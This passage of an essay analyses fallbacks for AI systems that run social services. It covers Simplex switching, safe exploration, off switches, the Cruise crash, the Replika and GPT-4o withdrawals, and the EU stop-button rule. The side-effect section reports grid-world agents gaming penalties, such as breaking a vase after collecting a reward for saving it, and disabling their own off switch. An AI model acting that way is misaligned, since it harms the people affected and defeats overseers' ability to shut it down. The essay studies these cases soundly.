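Later results are mixed. *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants were paid in advance for a task. Anyone who broke the contract kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Average performance was the same with no fine, a low fine and a fine proportional to the extra work, because fines made participants who cared about others less likely to do the task and selfish participants more likely to do it. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, and so could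 not be seen as compensation, it increased compliance among those who cared about others. This supports the idea that people can treat a fine as a price, but the experiment did not test whether the effect lasts after a fine ends, because no treatment withdrew the fine. In an online survey about an imagined day-care centre, a fine reduced stated lateness, which returned to its original level once the fine ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than observed behaviour, but the original experiment's evidence for persistence comes from only six centres.

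### Past policy as part of the state

In control theory, a system's state has to include everything about its past that affects its future. The six centres had the same contract, closing time and rule on lateness in week 20 as in week 4, but average lateness had more than doubled. The rule in force is therefore not enough to describe a centre's state.

The simplest repair is a variable that records whether the centre has ever charged a fine. Let f be 1 in a week with a fine and 0 otherwise, and let m be the memory of past fines. Then

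m(t + 1) = max(m(t), f(t)),

so m can change from 0 to 1 but never back. In the Haifa data, m matters a great deal. Once parents had adjusted, f hardly mattered at all: average lateness was 18.5 with the fine and 18.7 without it. (If the survey results are nearer the truth, m should fade with time, and a modeller would have to estimate how fast.)

Suppose the teachers can cope with up to 12 late pick-ups a week, and the fallback is to cancel the fine. A model fitted to the first four weeks predicts that lateness will return to 8, so the fallback appears to work. A model that includes m places an average centre that has charged the fine for two months outside that fallback's recoverable set. The centre may still be inside the viability kernel. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, and they mention American centres, which they did not study, that announce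 high charges from the start and seem to have few late parents. A steep charge might restore what Verbruggen calls functional performance, even if parents never again see lateness as they used to. But engineers would then have to verify the steep charge as the fallback, for parents who have already experienced the small fine.

Adding memory makes the calculation much larger. If a city has ten possible measures, and the model records only whether the city has ever tried each one, each state of the original model splits into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. Recording the order and dates of the measures would add many more. Some effects are also hard to observe, since a monitor can easily look up whether a centre charged a fine, but not what the parents concluded from it.

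### Fuel, altitude and the safety proof

An engineer could accept all of this and still deny that it is a problem for Simplex, because the proof guarantees only that the system stays admissible, not that it returns to its starting state. The F-16 that Auto GCAS saved over Arizona did not have to climb back to 17,000 feet to be safe. A quantity that moves in only one direction, such as an aircraft's remaining fuel or m, is just another state variable.

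The safety proof does not fail merely because withdrawal does not restore the earlier state. In the technology model, experience with the dirty technology is permanent, but a society that starts the subsidy early enough still reaches the shelter.

However, fuel also shows when irreversibility becomes dangerous. Suppose the fallback is to fly to the nearest airfield, which is an hour away. An aircraft with three hours of fuel is in the recoverable set, but the same aircraft at the same place and speed with 50 minutes of fuel is not. Burning fuel harms nobody, but it reduces the number of places from which the fallback works. Pilots can manage this because they have a fuel gauge and know how fast the aircraft burns fuel.

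Irreversibility therefore defeats switching only when the irreversible step is the harm itself, or when the step shrinks the recoverable set and the monitor does not account for this in time. These cases correspond roughly to Sunstein's unique losses and lost options.

A death or the publication of a person's medical records is a harm of the first type. Simplex can still prevent such a harm if the model predicts it, because the monitor then treats it like any other inadmissible state. Switching fails if the harm is also the first sign that something is wrong. This can happen in the guaranteed-safe proposal, where the alarm responds to failures of the world model.

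A shrinking recoverable set is harder to notice, since every constraint may still hold. Suppose a city relies on a team of traffic engineers to set its automated tolls by hand if the system fails. If the city lets the team go after some quiet years, queues don't get longer that day, but the fallback no longer exists. Sometimes the fallback still exists but can no longer bring the system back to safety, as when Canada closed the northern cod fishery after the stock had collapsed.

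The fallback can also have irreversible effects. Sunstein points out that measures against climate change may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has lasting risks, and that money spent on cutting emissions is gone even if the cuts prove unnecessary. He concludes that the usual problem is "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A switching rule that counted only the AI system's lasting effects would switch to the fallback too readily.

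### Learning the edge by trial

If nobody can calculate the boundary of the recoverable set, one could look for it by trial and error. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which software learns from the results of its own actions. It usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and rewards.

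Many results in the field assume that every mistake is recoverable. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call a process ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other. In such a process, they write, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", and a learner can safely favour whatever it has tried least. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) similarly defines a Markov chain, which involves no choice of action, as ergodic if every state can lead to every other and the chain does not get trapped in a cycle. A robot helicopter does not satisfy the recoverability assumption, because it cannot recover by itself from a crash.

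Moldovan and Abbeel replace the assumption with a condition on the learner's policy. Suppose somebody recalls the helicopter at an unpredictable time T, when it is in state S(T). The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π for which

E[ Pr(π leads from S(T) back to the home state) ] ≥ δ.

The expectation is taken over both the learner's uncertainty about how the world works and the places exploration might have taken the learner by then. The learner must use the same return policy for every version of the world it considers possible. In one example, the way home runs through one state in half of these versions and through another state in the other half. A way home always exists, but the trip is unsafe because the learner doesn't know which way it is. This example illustrates the difference between a viability kernel and a recoverable set.

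Another of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples shows that a list of safe states is not enough, because safety can also depend on how often the learner visits a state. A step with a small risk of disaster may be acceptable once but almost certainly fatal if repeated forever. Checking for a δ-safe policy is also NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute, which they tested on grids of up to 50 by 100 cells and on a map of Martian terrain.

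Simplex does not require a system to be able to return to its starting state, but this ability is valuable to a learner because, without it, the first experiment may prevent any others.

### Expanding a known safe set

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, start from a few states known to be safe and expand outwards. Each state has a safety value, unknown at first, that must stay above a threshold h. The method assumes that this value changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states. If measurements show that the value at a state s′ is at least l, then a state s at distance d is also safe whenever

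l − L × d ≥ h.

The learner may visit a state s only if it can reach s and return to the earlier safe set through safe states. It then measures the state it is least certain about among those that could extend the set, updates its estimates and repeats. With high probability, the learner explores everything it can reach safely, up to a chosen accuracy, without taking an unsafe step.

The city's tolls must keep the queue on the hospital road under five minutes. The safety value is the number of minutes to spare, so h = 0. At a toll of $4 the queue lasts at most three minutes, so l = 2. If each dollar of change in the toll alters the queue by at most half a minute, then L = 0.5 and every toll from zero to $8 is safe. If the true figure is one minute per dollar, an $8 toll could produce a seven-minute queue. A cautious city might assume four minutes per dollar, but it could then try only tolls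 within 50 cents of the current one. If its machines take only whole dollars, it could not try any other toll and so would learn nothing about the others.

Later research found both problems in SafeOpt, the method that Turchetta and colleagues extended, and in its successors. These methods also need a bound on how sharply the unknown function can vary. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), nobody can currently derive such a bound from reasonable prior knowledge in practical cases. Too low a bound easily leads to safety violations, and too high a bound can leave the learner stuck. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type methods in practice while they rely on this kind of bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) addresses this by estimating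 the bound from data, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. It also notes that the maximum rate of change, the L of the example, is similarly hard to estimate. Such a proof still relies on some regularity in the function, because no finite set of measurements can rule out a sudden jump between them.

People sometimes react abruptly to a small change. Gneezy and Rustichini also describe an experiment in which students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test for a flat fee. Some received an additional 0.10 shekels for each correct answer, and they did worse than students who were offered no extra payment. The extra payment was close to zero, but offering it apparently changed how the students saw the task. A learner that measured distance by the size of the payment would have classed the offer as a small, harmless step. A modeller who knew about the effect in advance could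 avoid this error by treating "no payment" and "some payment" as distant states.

The method of Turchetta and colleagues also requires knowing exactly which state each action leads to. In their rover example, the effect of each movement is known in advance, and only the safety of the ground has to be learned. In social policy, how people will respond is usually the main unknown.

### Asking for help

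*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains why a learner needs some outside knowledge. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The learner can tell them apart only by trying one, and it can't reverse that choice. The paper therefore lets the learner ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, and assumes that what it learns in one state carries over to similar states. Under these conditions, the paper proves that the learner's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both tend to zero, even when some errors are permanent.

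This is a considerable advance, but the bound becomes tight only over a very long run. If similarity between states has n dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Making the average bound ten times smaller therefore takes 10²ⁿ⁺² times as many steps, which is 10,000 times as many with one dimension and 100 million times as many with three. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, and it is unclear who could serve as the mentor for a policy that no society has tried.

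Robots can also get help after a mistake. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, built a learner that detects when it has entered a state it cannot leave, such as after pushing an object off the table, and asks for help. Someone outside the system then puts the object back. The learner learns to avoid these states and needs fewer interventions than earlier methods.

Societies rarely have anyone in that position. They also offer few repeat trials, because people remember the earlier ones. Each Haifa centre could introduce its first fine only once, and a second attempt with the same parents would have started from m = 1. New families arrive, but they talk to the old ones. Other towns can serve as further trials only as far as they resemble the first and have not heard what happened there. Slow effects also limit the number of trials. If a policy takes ten years to show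 its consequences, a government could observe five successive trials in half a century, during which much else would change.

Trial and error is more promising for small measures with quick, visible effects. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a novice learns to fly a model helicopter, at first keeping it low enough to land safely if switched off. A city can do something similar by testing a toll on one road for a month, provided that ending the test leaves traffic within its limits. Because such a test stays close to conditions the city can safely return to, the city would learn little about a toll on every road, which may change where people live and work. The city would rely most on its fallback under those changed conditions.

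## Why doing nothing is not a neutral fallback

A city that ends a one-month toll trial on a single road returns to familiar traffic. But if an AI system has set the toll on every road for years, abolishing the tolls produces traffic that nobody has seen before. People keep driving after the system stops, so doing nothing works as a fallback only if the society is in the shelter, where its course without intervention stays admissible.

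A designer who wants a more definite fallback than "off" has four obvious options: halt the activity, freeze the current policy, revert to the previous policy, or hand the decisions to people.

### Four fallbacks for a claims office

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims a week. It used to employ 100 people who could each decide 100 claims a week, just enough to keep up. It then gave the decisions to an AI system and cut the staff to 20, who now answer questions and hear complaints. The agency must never have more than 20,000 claims waiting, and it may refuse no more than 200 valid claims a week.

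For two years the agency stays within both limits. Meanwhile claimants start to describe their circumstances in new ways, the AI system misreads some of the new wording, and it begins to refuse 600 valid claims a week. An alarm goes off, and the agency has to choose a fallback.

| Fallback | What happens each week | Who bears the harm | Does the agency stay within its limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Nobody decides any claims, and 10,000 join the queue. | Every new claimant | No. The queue reaches 20,000 after two weeks and goes on growing. |
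| Freeze | The AI system goes on deciding by its current rules. | The 600 people whose valid claims it refuses | No. Wrong refusals are already three times the limit. |
| Revert | Twenty staff apply the old procedure and clear 2,000 claims, and 8,000 join the queue. | The people behind those 8,000 claims | No. The queue reaches 20,000 after two and a half weeks. |
| Hand over | Twenty staff try to decide all 10,000 claims as they see fit. | The staff, and claimants whose cases they rush | Nobody knows, because nobody has tried it. |

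A one-afternoon halt would do little damage. It would also stop the wrong refusals, but it would leave those 600 people and 9,400 others without a decision. For somebody with no savings, a payment that doesn't arrive may be as bad as a refusal.

Freezing a social policy leaves a known fault in place, although it harms the fewest people per week. Black-box Simplex can repeat its last command forever, but only after the monitor has checked that this is safe. Nobody has made that check for a frozen social policy, and the conditions around it keep changing. If prices rise by 5 per cent a year, a benefit frozen at $200 a week will buy in five years only what $157 buys today.

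The agency can bring back the old rules in a day, but those rules assumed 100 trained people, and restoring that staff would take much longer. The claimants have changed too, like the parents in Haifa who kept arriving late after the fine ended.

Handing control to people isn't necessarily safe, even if it sounds like the most cautious option. An official with 100 claims to decide in a 40-hour week has 24 minutes for each. If the workload rises to 500 claims after two years without practice, the same official has less than five minutes for each. People can deal with cases that no designer foresaw, unlike a fixed procedure, but Simplex needs a fallback whose results somebody has verified. Auto GCAS does the reverse, handing control from a person to a machine.

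The agency could do better by combining two of the candidates. Suppose the AI system refuses 1,500 claims a week, including the 600 valid ones. The 20 staff have time to review all 1,500 properly, at 75 claims each. If the agency freezes the approvals and sends every refusal to a person, no queue builds up, and the agency meets the limit on wrong refusals as long as the reviewers spot at least two thirds of the valid claims. But to find this workable fallback, the agency has to know that the errors are among the refusals, and an alarm may show only that claimants no longer behave as the model predicts.

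### A car that pulled over

Road vehicles are the standard example of a system that can safely stop. When an automated car cannot continue its trip, it should reach what developers call a "minimal risk condition". *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains that the engineering document behind the term defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available, and safety is outside the document's stated scope.

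On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. By Cruise's account, the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact. One twentieth of a second after stopping, it moved off again with her still underneath, to pull over and reach its minimal risk condition. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped only because its software detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise it might have gone as far as 100 feet.

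If the Cruise car had stayed where it was after the collision, it would not have dragged the pedestrian. But always stopping on the spot can also harm people. Cruise cars had already obstructed emergency crews, and stranded robotaxis had blocked streets in well-publicised incidents. Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have led designers to prefer clearing the lane. He thinks a short wait for remote assistance would have been justified after a collision. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already dragging her.

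The right fallback that evening depended on whether anybody was under the car, and the software got that wrong. The failure was as much in observation as in the fallback, and one crash doesn't show that stopping is usually dangerous. In most situations, a car stopped at the kerb will stay safe for hours. A claims office has no comparable safe state, because new claims keep arriving when it stops work.

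### Inaction baselines

Researchers who study the side effects of AI systems have had to define inaction precisely. They want an AI agent to do its task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. One method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward as

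r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where r is the reward for the task, s the actual state, s′ a baseline state for comparison, and d a measure of how far the two differ. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. There are three natural choices for the baseline:

- the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began;
- the inaction baseline, meaning the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything;
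- the stepwise inaction baseline, meaning the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until a moment ago and then done nothing.

"Doing nothing" here is a special action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. With the starting state as the baseline, the eaten sushi counts as damage because it can't be restored. The agent therefore took the dish off the belt before the person could eat, under two of the three measures of difference the researchers tried. It left the dish alone with either of the inaction baselines.

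In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a belt. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the inaction baseline. With most versions of the penalty, the agent saved the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back, because it penalizes each change only once, when the agent causes it.

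*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) combines the stepwise baseline with a measure of how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. Krakovna and colleagues propose measuring the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states. Both measures did well in the sushi, vase and other tests when combined with the stepwise baseline. To count delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the method must also project the actual and baseline states forward under continued inaction.

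The stepwise baseline can still fail to penalize damage the agent causes. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a different default, such as following the road, but admit that this is hard to define independently of the task.

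A society that relies on an AI system is like the car on the winding road. Suppose the claims agency is down to 20 staff and uses the three baselines to measure the effect of switching the AI system off. Without the system, the staff can decide 2,000 claims a week. The agency made 10,000 decisions a week in the starting state, so that baseline gives a loss of 8,000. The inaction baseline also gives a loss of 8,000, because the agency would still be making 10,000 decisions a week if it had never bought the system and had kept its staff. The stepwise baseline gives zero, because it compares switching off with switching off. On the first day, when the agency still has all 100 staff, all three baselines give zero, and they differ only as people leave.

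Krakovna and colleagues designed their penalty to evaluate an agent's actions, so its inability to evaluate a shutdown is not a defect. Borrowing its definition of inaction for a fallback would be a mistake. Using the starting state instead would not solve the problem, because an AI system penalised for any departure from that state would have a reason to obstruct the staff cuts, much as the agent in the grid world took the sushi away.

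The choice of baseline can also affect whether an agent can still be shut down. In one test, the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, several penalties that counted only losses led the agent to disable the switch, while those that counted every change did not. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent left the switch working under every penalty.

### Replika and GPT-4o

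Companies have sometimes withdrawn all or part of an AI system from people who had come to rely on it. Many users of Replika, an app that lets people talk to an artificial companion, regard the companion as a friend or partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. On 24 March, it let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

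De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of posts containing terms related to poor mental health, such as "I want to die", rose from 0.13 per cent (4 of 3,072) to 0.65 per cent (63 of 9,721). These figures describe people who chose to post, and a before-and-after comparison can't prove that the update caused the distress. But the researchers also read 100 posts about serious problems such as depression, and found that the writers explicitly described their own struggles in 34 and blamed the changes to Replika in 32.

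An experiment by the same researchers tested whether reverting repairs the damage. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some imagined that their companion had turned cold and rejected them, others that it had not changed. Within each group, some also learned that they could go back to the old version. The researchers measured mourning on a 100-point scale:

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to revert |
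|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Companion does not change | 8.5 | 16.2 |

The option to revert reduced mourning after the cold update by less than a quarter. It also slightly increased mourning among people whose companion had not changed, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden difference. These answers suggest that the option to revert is a partial remedy, but they concern an imagined event, and real users might feel better once they had the old companion back.

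OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o affected a general-purpose product. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. Most users lost access to the old model immediately. After users protested, OpenAI restored it within days for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these customers had needed more time to move important uses to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

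Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13 per cent showed that the writer depended on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to it. One user who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so although they show the kinds of harm people reported, they provide almost no evidence of how many users were harmed. They also don't establish that GPT-5 was colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares successive GPT models, found no earlier published study that had measured the claims behind the complaints.

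Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and classified them with a language model's help. Users wrote about lost routines and relationships, and about whether the replacement was adequate and the decision reasonable. Wu concludes that a technically newer version does not necessarily replace the old one for users.

Keeping GPT-4o was not neutral either. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as reducing unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model partway through, whichever model the user had chosen. This is close to a Simplex switch, although nobody had verified the second model as Simplex requires. Users objected to this practice too.

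OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, and did so on 13 February. By then, 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to an OpenAI figure reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Two weeks' notice may have made the second removal less disruptive, but the two removals are hard to compare because so few people still used the model.

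OpenAI reversed its first withdrawal within days and Replika partly reversed its own within weeks, both after users objected. A designer who relies on withdrawal as the fallback has to ask whether the operator can maintain it for as long as necessary.

### Laws that assume a safe halt

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to intervene in its operation or to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

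This duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in 2026 that an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, also lists biometrics, migration and access to essential services. The start date for systems built into regulated products, such as machinery, is 2 August 2028.

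The paragraph refers to the state of the AI system. When a robot arm in a factory halts, the software and its surroundings stop together, so one description covers both. But in the claims office, the software could stop cleanly, with no lost records or half-made payments, and be in a safe state in that narrow sense while 8,000 more people a week wait for a decision. An agency could satisfy the paragraph, read this way, without asking whether the office is in a shelter.

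A legal duty to provide a safe halt doesn't ensure that a safe state exists. Lawmakers still had good reasons to require a stop button. Some faults are worse than any interruption, and the power to intervene also lets an agency take partial measures, such as sending every refusal to a person.

Montana considered a more demanding rule and then dropped it. As introduced, Senate Bill 212, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), would have required an organisation using an AI system to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the system and return to human control within a reasonable time. The organisation would also have had to consider the disruption that a full shutdown might cause, and to carry out a yearly test of a plan for running the facility without the AI. These provisions come closer to Simplex than the European rule does, because they cover both the harm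 from switching and whether the fallback works.

Montana's legislature removed the requirements to shut down and return to human control before passing the bill. The law in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised national or international framework, but the organisation doesn't have to develop the policy until "after deploying the system". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the change as a softening of the rules. An organisation may include a tested fallback in its policy, but the section doesn't require one. A benefits agency on the same timetable could begin its plan after the 80 staff had gone.

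### While the system is new

Supporters of the off switch can fairly say that inaction is neutral while a system is new and marginal. If the claims agency had switched off its AI system on the first afternoon, nobody would have gone without a decision. When California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, San Francisco still had buses, taxis and private cars. In April 2025, OpenAI was able to roll back an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering because it still had the previous version.

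To see how long this holds, suppose the agency cuts four posts a week for 20 weeks. Its fallback is to return to the old procedure and recruit new staff, who need ten weeks before they can start. The office then has 100 people again.

| Weeks since automation | Staff left | Claims added to the queue each week after reverting | Claims waiting when the new staff start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
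| 5 | 80 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 60 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 8,000 | 80,000 |

With a limit of 20,000 waiting claims, the fallback works up to week 5 and fails from then on. The recoverable set for this fallback ends at 80 staff. The service's performance doesn't show when staffing falls below this level, because the AI system decides every claim on time in weeks 4, 6 and 20. A monitor would have to count trained staff as well as waiting claims. After a failure, 100 people could only keep pace with new claims, so a queue of 80,000 would not shrink. With 120 people, it would take 40 weeks to clear.

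The objection is right about the early weeks, and it would stay right for years if the agency kept at least 80 staff and kept them in practice. It depends on how much of the old capacity remains, and the new system's age is a poor guide to that. An agency that dismissed 80 people in the first week would leave the recoverable set immediately. A system can also be marginal overall but important to the people who still rely on it. One in a thousand is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, but a user in that share may have built a business around GPT-4o.

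Timing also counts against the objection. An alarm about changed behaviour can sound only after people have had time to change and the monitor has had time to detect it. In the Haifa day-care centres, lateness was still rising in the second month of the fine. If the agency needs eight weeks of data to detect a change in claimants' behaviour, it will have 68 staff when the alarm sounds, and reverting will leave 32,000 claims waiting before the new recruits start. Some faults show up on the first day, and the off switch works well for those. But the agency will probably discover a gradual change in how people respond when it can no longer simply switch off.

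Even on the first day, reverting only restores the earlier conditions, which may have been unsafe. If the old office had been refusing 900 valid claims a week, returning to it would leave nobody worse off than before, but it would still break the limit of 200. Many Replika users wanted the earlier version back, but that version had led the Italian authority to intervene.

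## Who decides which states are safe

The claims agency had to keep wrong refusals to 200 a week. If the limit had been 1,000, both the AI system, with 600 wrong refusals, and the old office, with 900, would have met it, and the agency would have had nothing to repair. Every recoverable set depends on limits that somebody has chosen. Engineers usually get their limits from a customer or a regulator, but in a society the people who must live with the limits disagree about them.

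Viability theory takes the choice of admissible states as given. Heitzig and colleagues describe theirs as those that meet "some generally agreed environmental and living standards", and suggest taking the standards from the human rights charter or the United Nations' development goals. Alternatively, a state could count as admissible if it resembles conditions during the Holocene, the period since the last ice age, to which human societies have adapted. A world with a Holocene climate and mass poverty would meet the climate standard but not the development goals. Researchers can use the theory to compute a shelter for either definition, but not to choose between them.

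### Wicked problems

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber explained in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) why planners can't expect to start with an agreed goal. They called most problems in science and engineering "tame": like a chess player looking for checkmate, the person solving one knows what the task is and can tell when it is finished. They called problems of social policy "wicked" because these have no definitive formulation and no point at which the work is clearly done, and because different groups judge the solutions by different values. In their example of poverty, someone who blames low incomes on the labour market will want different measures from someone who blames schools or poor health, so how people describe the problem largely determines which solution they choose.

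Disputes over which states are safe can start before anyone sets a limit, because someone must first choose the variables that the Simplex monitor tracks. The city with automated tolls tracks the queue on the road to the hospital. If drivers avoid the toll by using a side street, the people who live there may suffer noise and danger that the model omits. Townend, French and Nicholls (2024), in *Framing resilience to manage complex environmental systems*, find "always an element of subjectivity" both in selecting variables and in defining "safe".

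People can agree on some limits even if Rittel and Webber are right. Hardly anyone in the city wants ambulances stuck in traffic, and a limit that everybody accepts can go into the model just as it would for an aircraft.

### Planetary boundaries

The best-documented dispute over a safe set is about the nine "planetary boundaries" that 29 scholars led by Johan Rockström proposed in 2009. Together, the boundaries define a "safe operating space for humanity". *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework* (Biermann and Kim, 2020) reviews the debate that followed. The original limits included 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, ten extinctions a year per million species, and 35 million tonnes of nitrogen taken from the air each year. The world had already passed all three, and was taking about 121 million tonnes of nitrogen a year.

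Critics object that the numbers look like findings but contain value judgements. Castree, commenting on an essay by Rockström, argues that "safe operating space" is a normative concept presented as if it followed from the facts. Pickering and Persson (2019), in *Democratising planetary boundaries*, separate the facts from the value judgements. The temperature at which an ice sheet melts is a matter of fact, but how far to stay from it depends on how much risk people accept and how much weight they give to future generations. Some originators of the framework agree. Steffen, Rockström and Costanza, quoted by Pickering and Persson, wrote in 2011 that "the position of the boundary is a normative judgment", informed by science.

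Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017) replies to a different criticism. A group of ecologists had claimed that the framework's main authors invented a global tipping point for biodiversity. Rockström and two colleagues answered that a boundary is not a tipping point, and that they assume most of the nine processes have no global threshold. This answers the ecologists but strengthens the other criticism. If a process has a threshold, scientists can at least say where it is, even if the public has to decide how far from it to set the boundary. For a process without a threshold, such as the loss of species, the position of the boundary depends even more on judgement.

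Whether a limit is labelled a policy target or a natural boundary also affects who decides it. Biermann and Kim give the example of a limit on pollutants discharged into a lake. Elected officials would weigh a policy target against jobs and other needs, whereas experts would identify a natural boundary and officials would only have to enforce it. The decision can burden countries unequally. Since 2015, the framework's limit on cleared land has required the world to keep at least 75 per cent of its original forest, which demands more of countries that still have forests than of European countries that cleared theirs centuries ago.

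Disagreement about values doesn't always matter in practice. Biermann and Kim note that governments hardly argued about whether to restore the ozone layer. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, the world crossed the boundary for ozone depletion in the late 1980s and has since returned within it.

Once somebody has fixed the admissible set, the edge of a fallback's recoverable set is a question of fact, but people must still choose what chance of error to accept. The abstract of *Planetary Boundaries guide humanity's future on Earth*, a later review by Rockström, Donges and colleagues, describes the boundaries as levels that keep Holocene-like conditions "with high likelihood". Although scientists can estimate that likelihood, people have to decide how high it must be.

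### A fishery with two demands

Even if each group knows exactly what it wants, and each demand is reasonable, the demands may not fit together. Suppose a bay can hold at most 1,000 tonnes of fish. If the stock is S tonnes, it grows each year by

0.04 · S · (1 − S/1000) tonnes,

less whatever the boats catch. Growth is greatest at a stock of 500 tonnes, where it is 10 tonnes a year. One group, which cares about the seabirds that feed on the fish, wants the stock kept at 800 tonnes or more. The fishing village wants a catch of at least 8 tonnes a year.

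The village can meet the first demand from any stock of 800 tonnes or more by keeping its boats in port. It can also meet the second indefinitely, as long as the stock starts above about 276 tonnes. Growth equals 8 tonnes at stocks of about 276 and 724 tonnes, and between those levels the fish replace more than the village takes. If the stock starts above 724 tonnes, a catch of 8 tonnes brings it down to that level and holds it there.

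The two demands cannot both be met for ever. At 800 tonnes the fish replace only 6.4 tonnes a year, and at any higher stock they replace less. A catch of 8 tonnes therefore reduces the stock by at least 1.6 tonnes a year until it falls below the floor. No policy avoids this, so the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can meet all the limits for ever, is empty. But a full stock of 1,000 tonnes would take about 54 years, or two generations, to fall to 800, and both demands would be met during that time.

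Lowering the floor to 700 makes both demands possible, because growth there is 8.4 tonnes. The trade-off looks like this:

| Lowest permitted stock (tonnes) | Largest minimum catch the bay can sustain (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| 800 | 6.4 |
| 750 | 7.5 |
| 700 | 8.4 |
| 600 | 9.6 |
| 500 | 10.0 |

The change from possible to impossible is abrupt. If the village insists on 8 tonnes, every admissible stock is viable with a floor of 723, but none is with a floor of 724. Negotiators who settled on 725 because it was a round number would have agreed to terms the bay can't support.

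Researchers have long studied this kind of conflict in fisheries. Béné, Doyen and Gabay, in *A Viability Analysis for a Bio-Economic Model*, examine whether economic and biological limits are compatible with the dynamics of a stock. Eisenack, Scheffran and Kropp, in *Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries*, set two limits, a stock floor and a minimum catch. They say that facts alone cannot justify such limits, but the method can test whether a given set of limits is consistent. *On the set of robust sustainable thresholds for uncertain control systems* (2021) generalises the table above to an uncertain future by computing which combinations of limits a system can sustain in every scenario considered.

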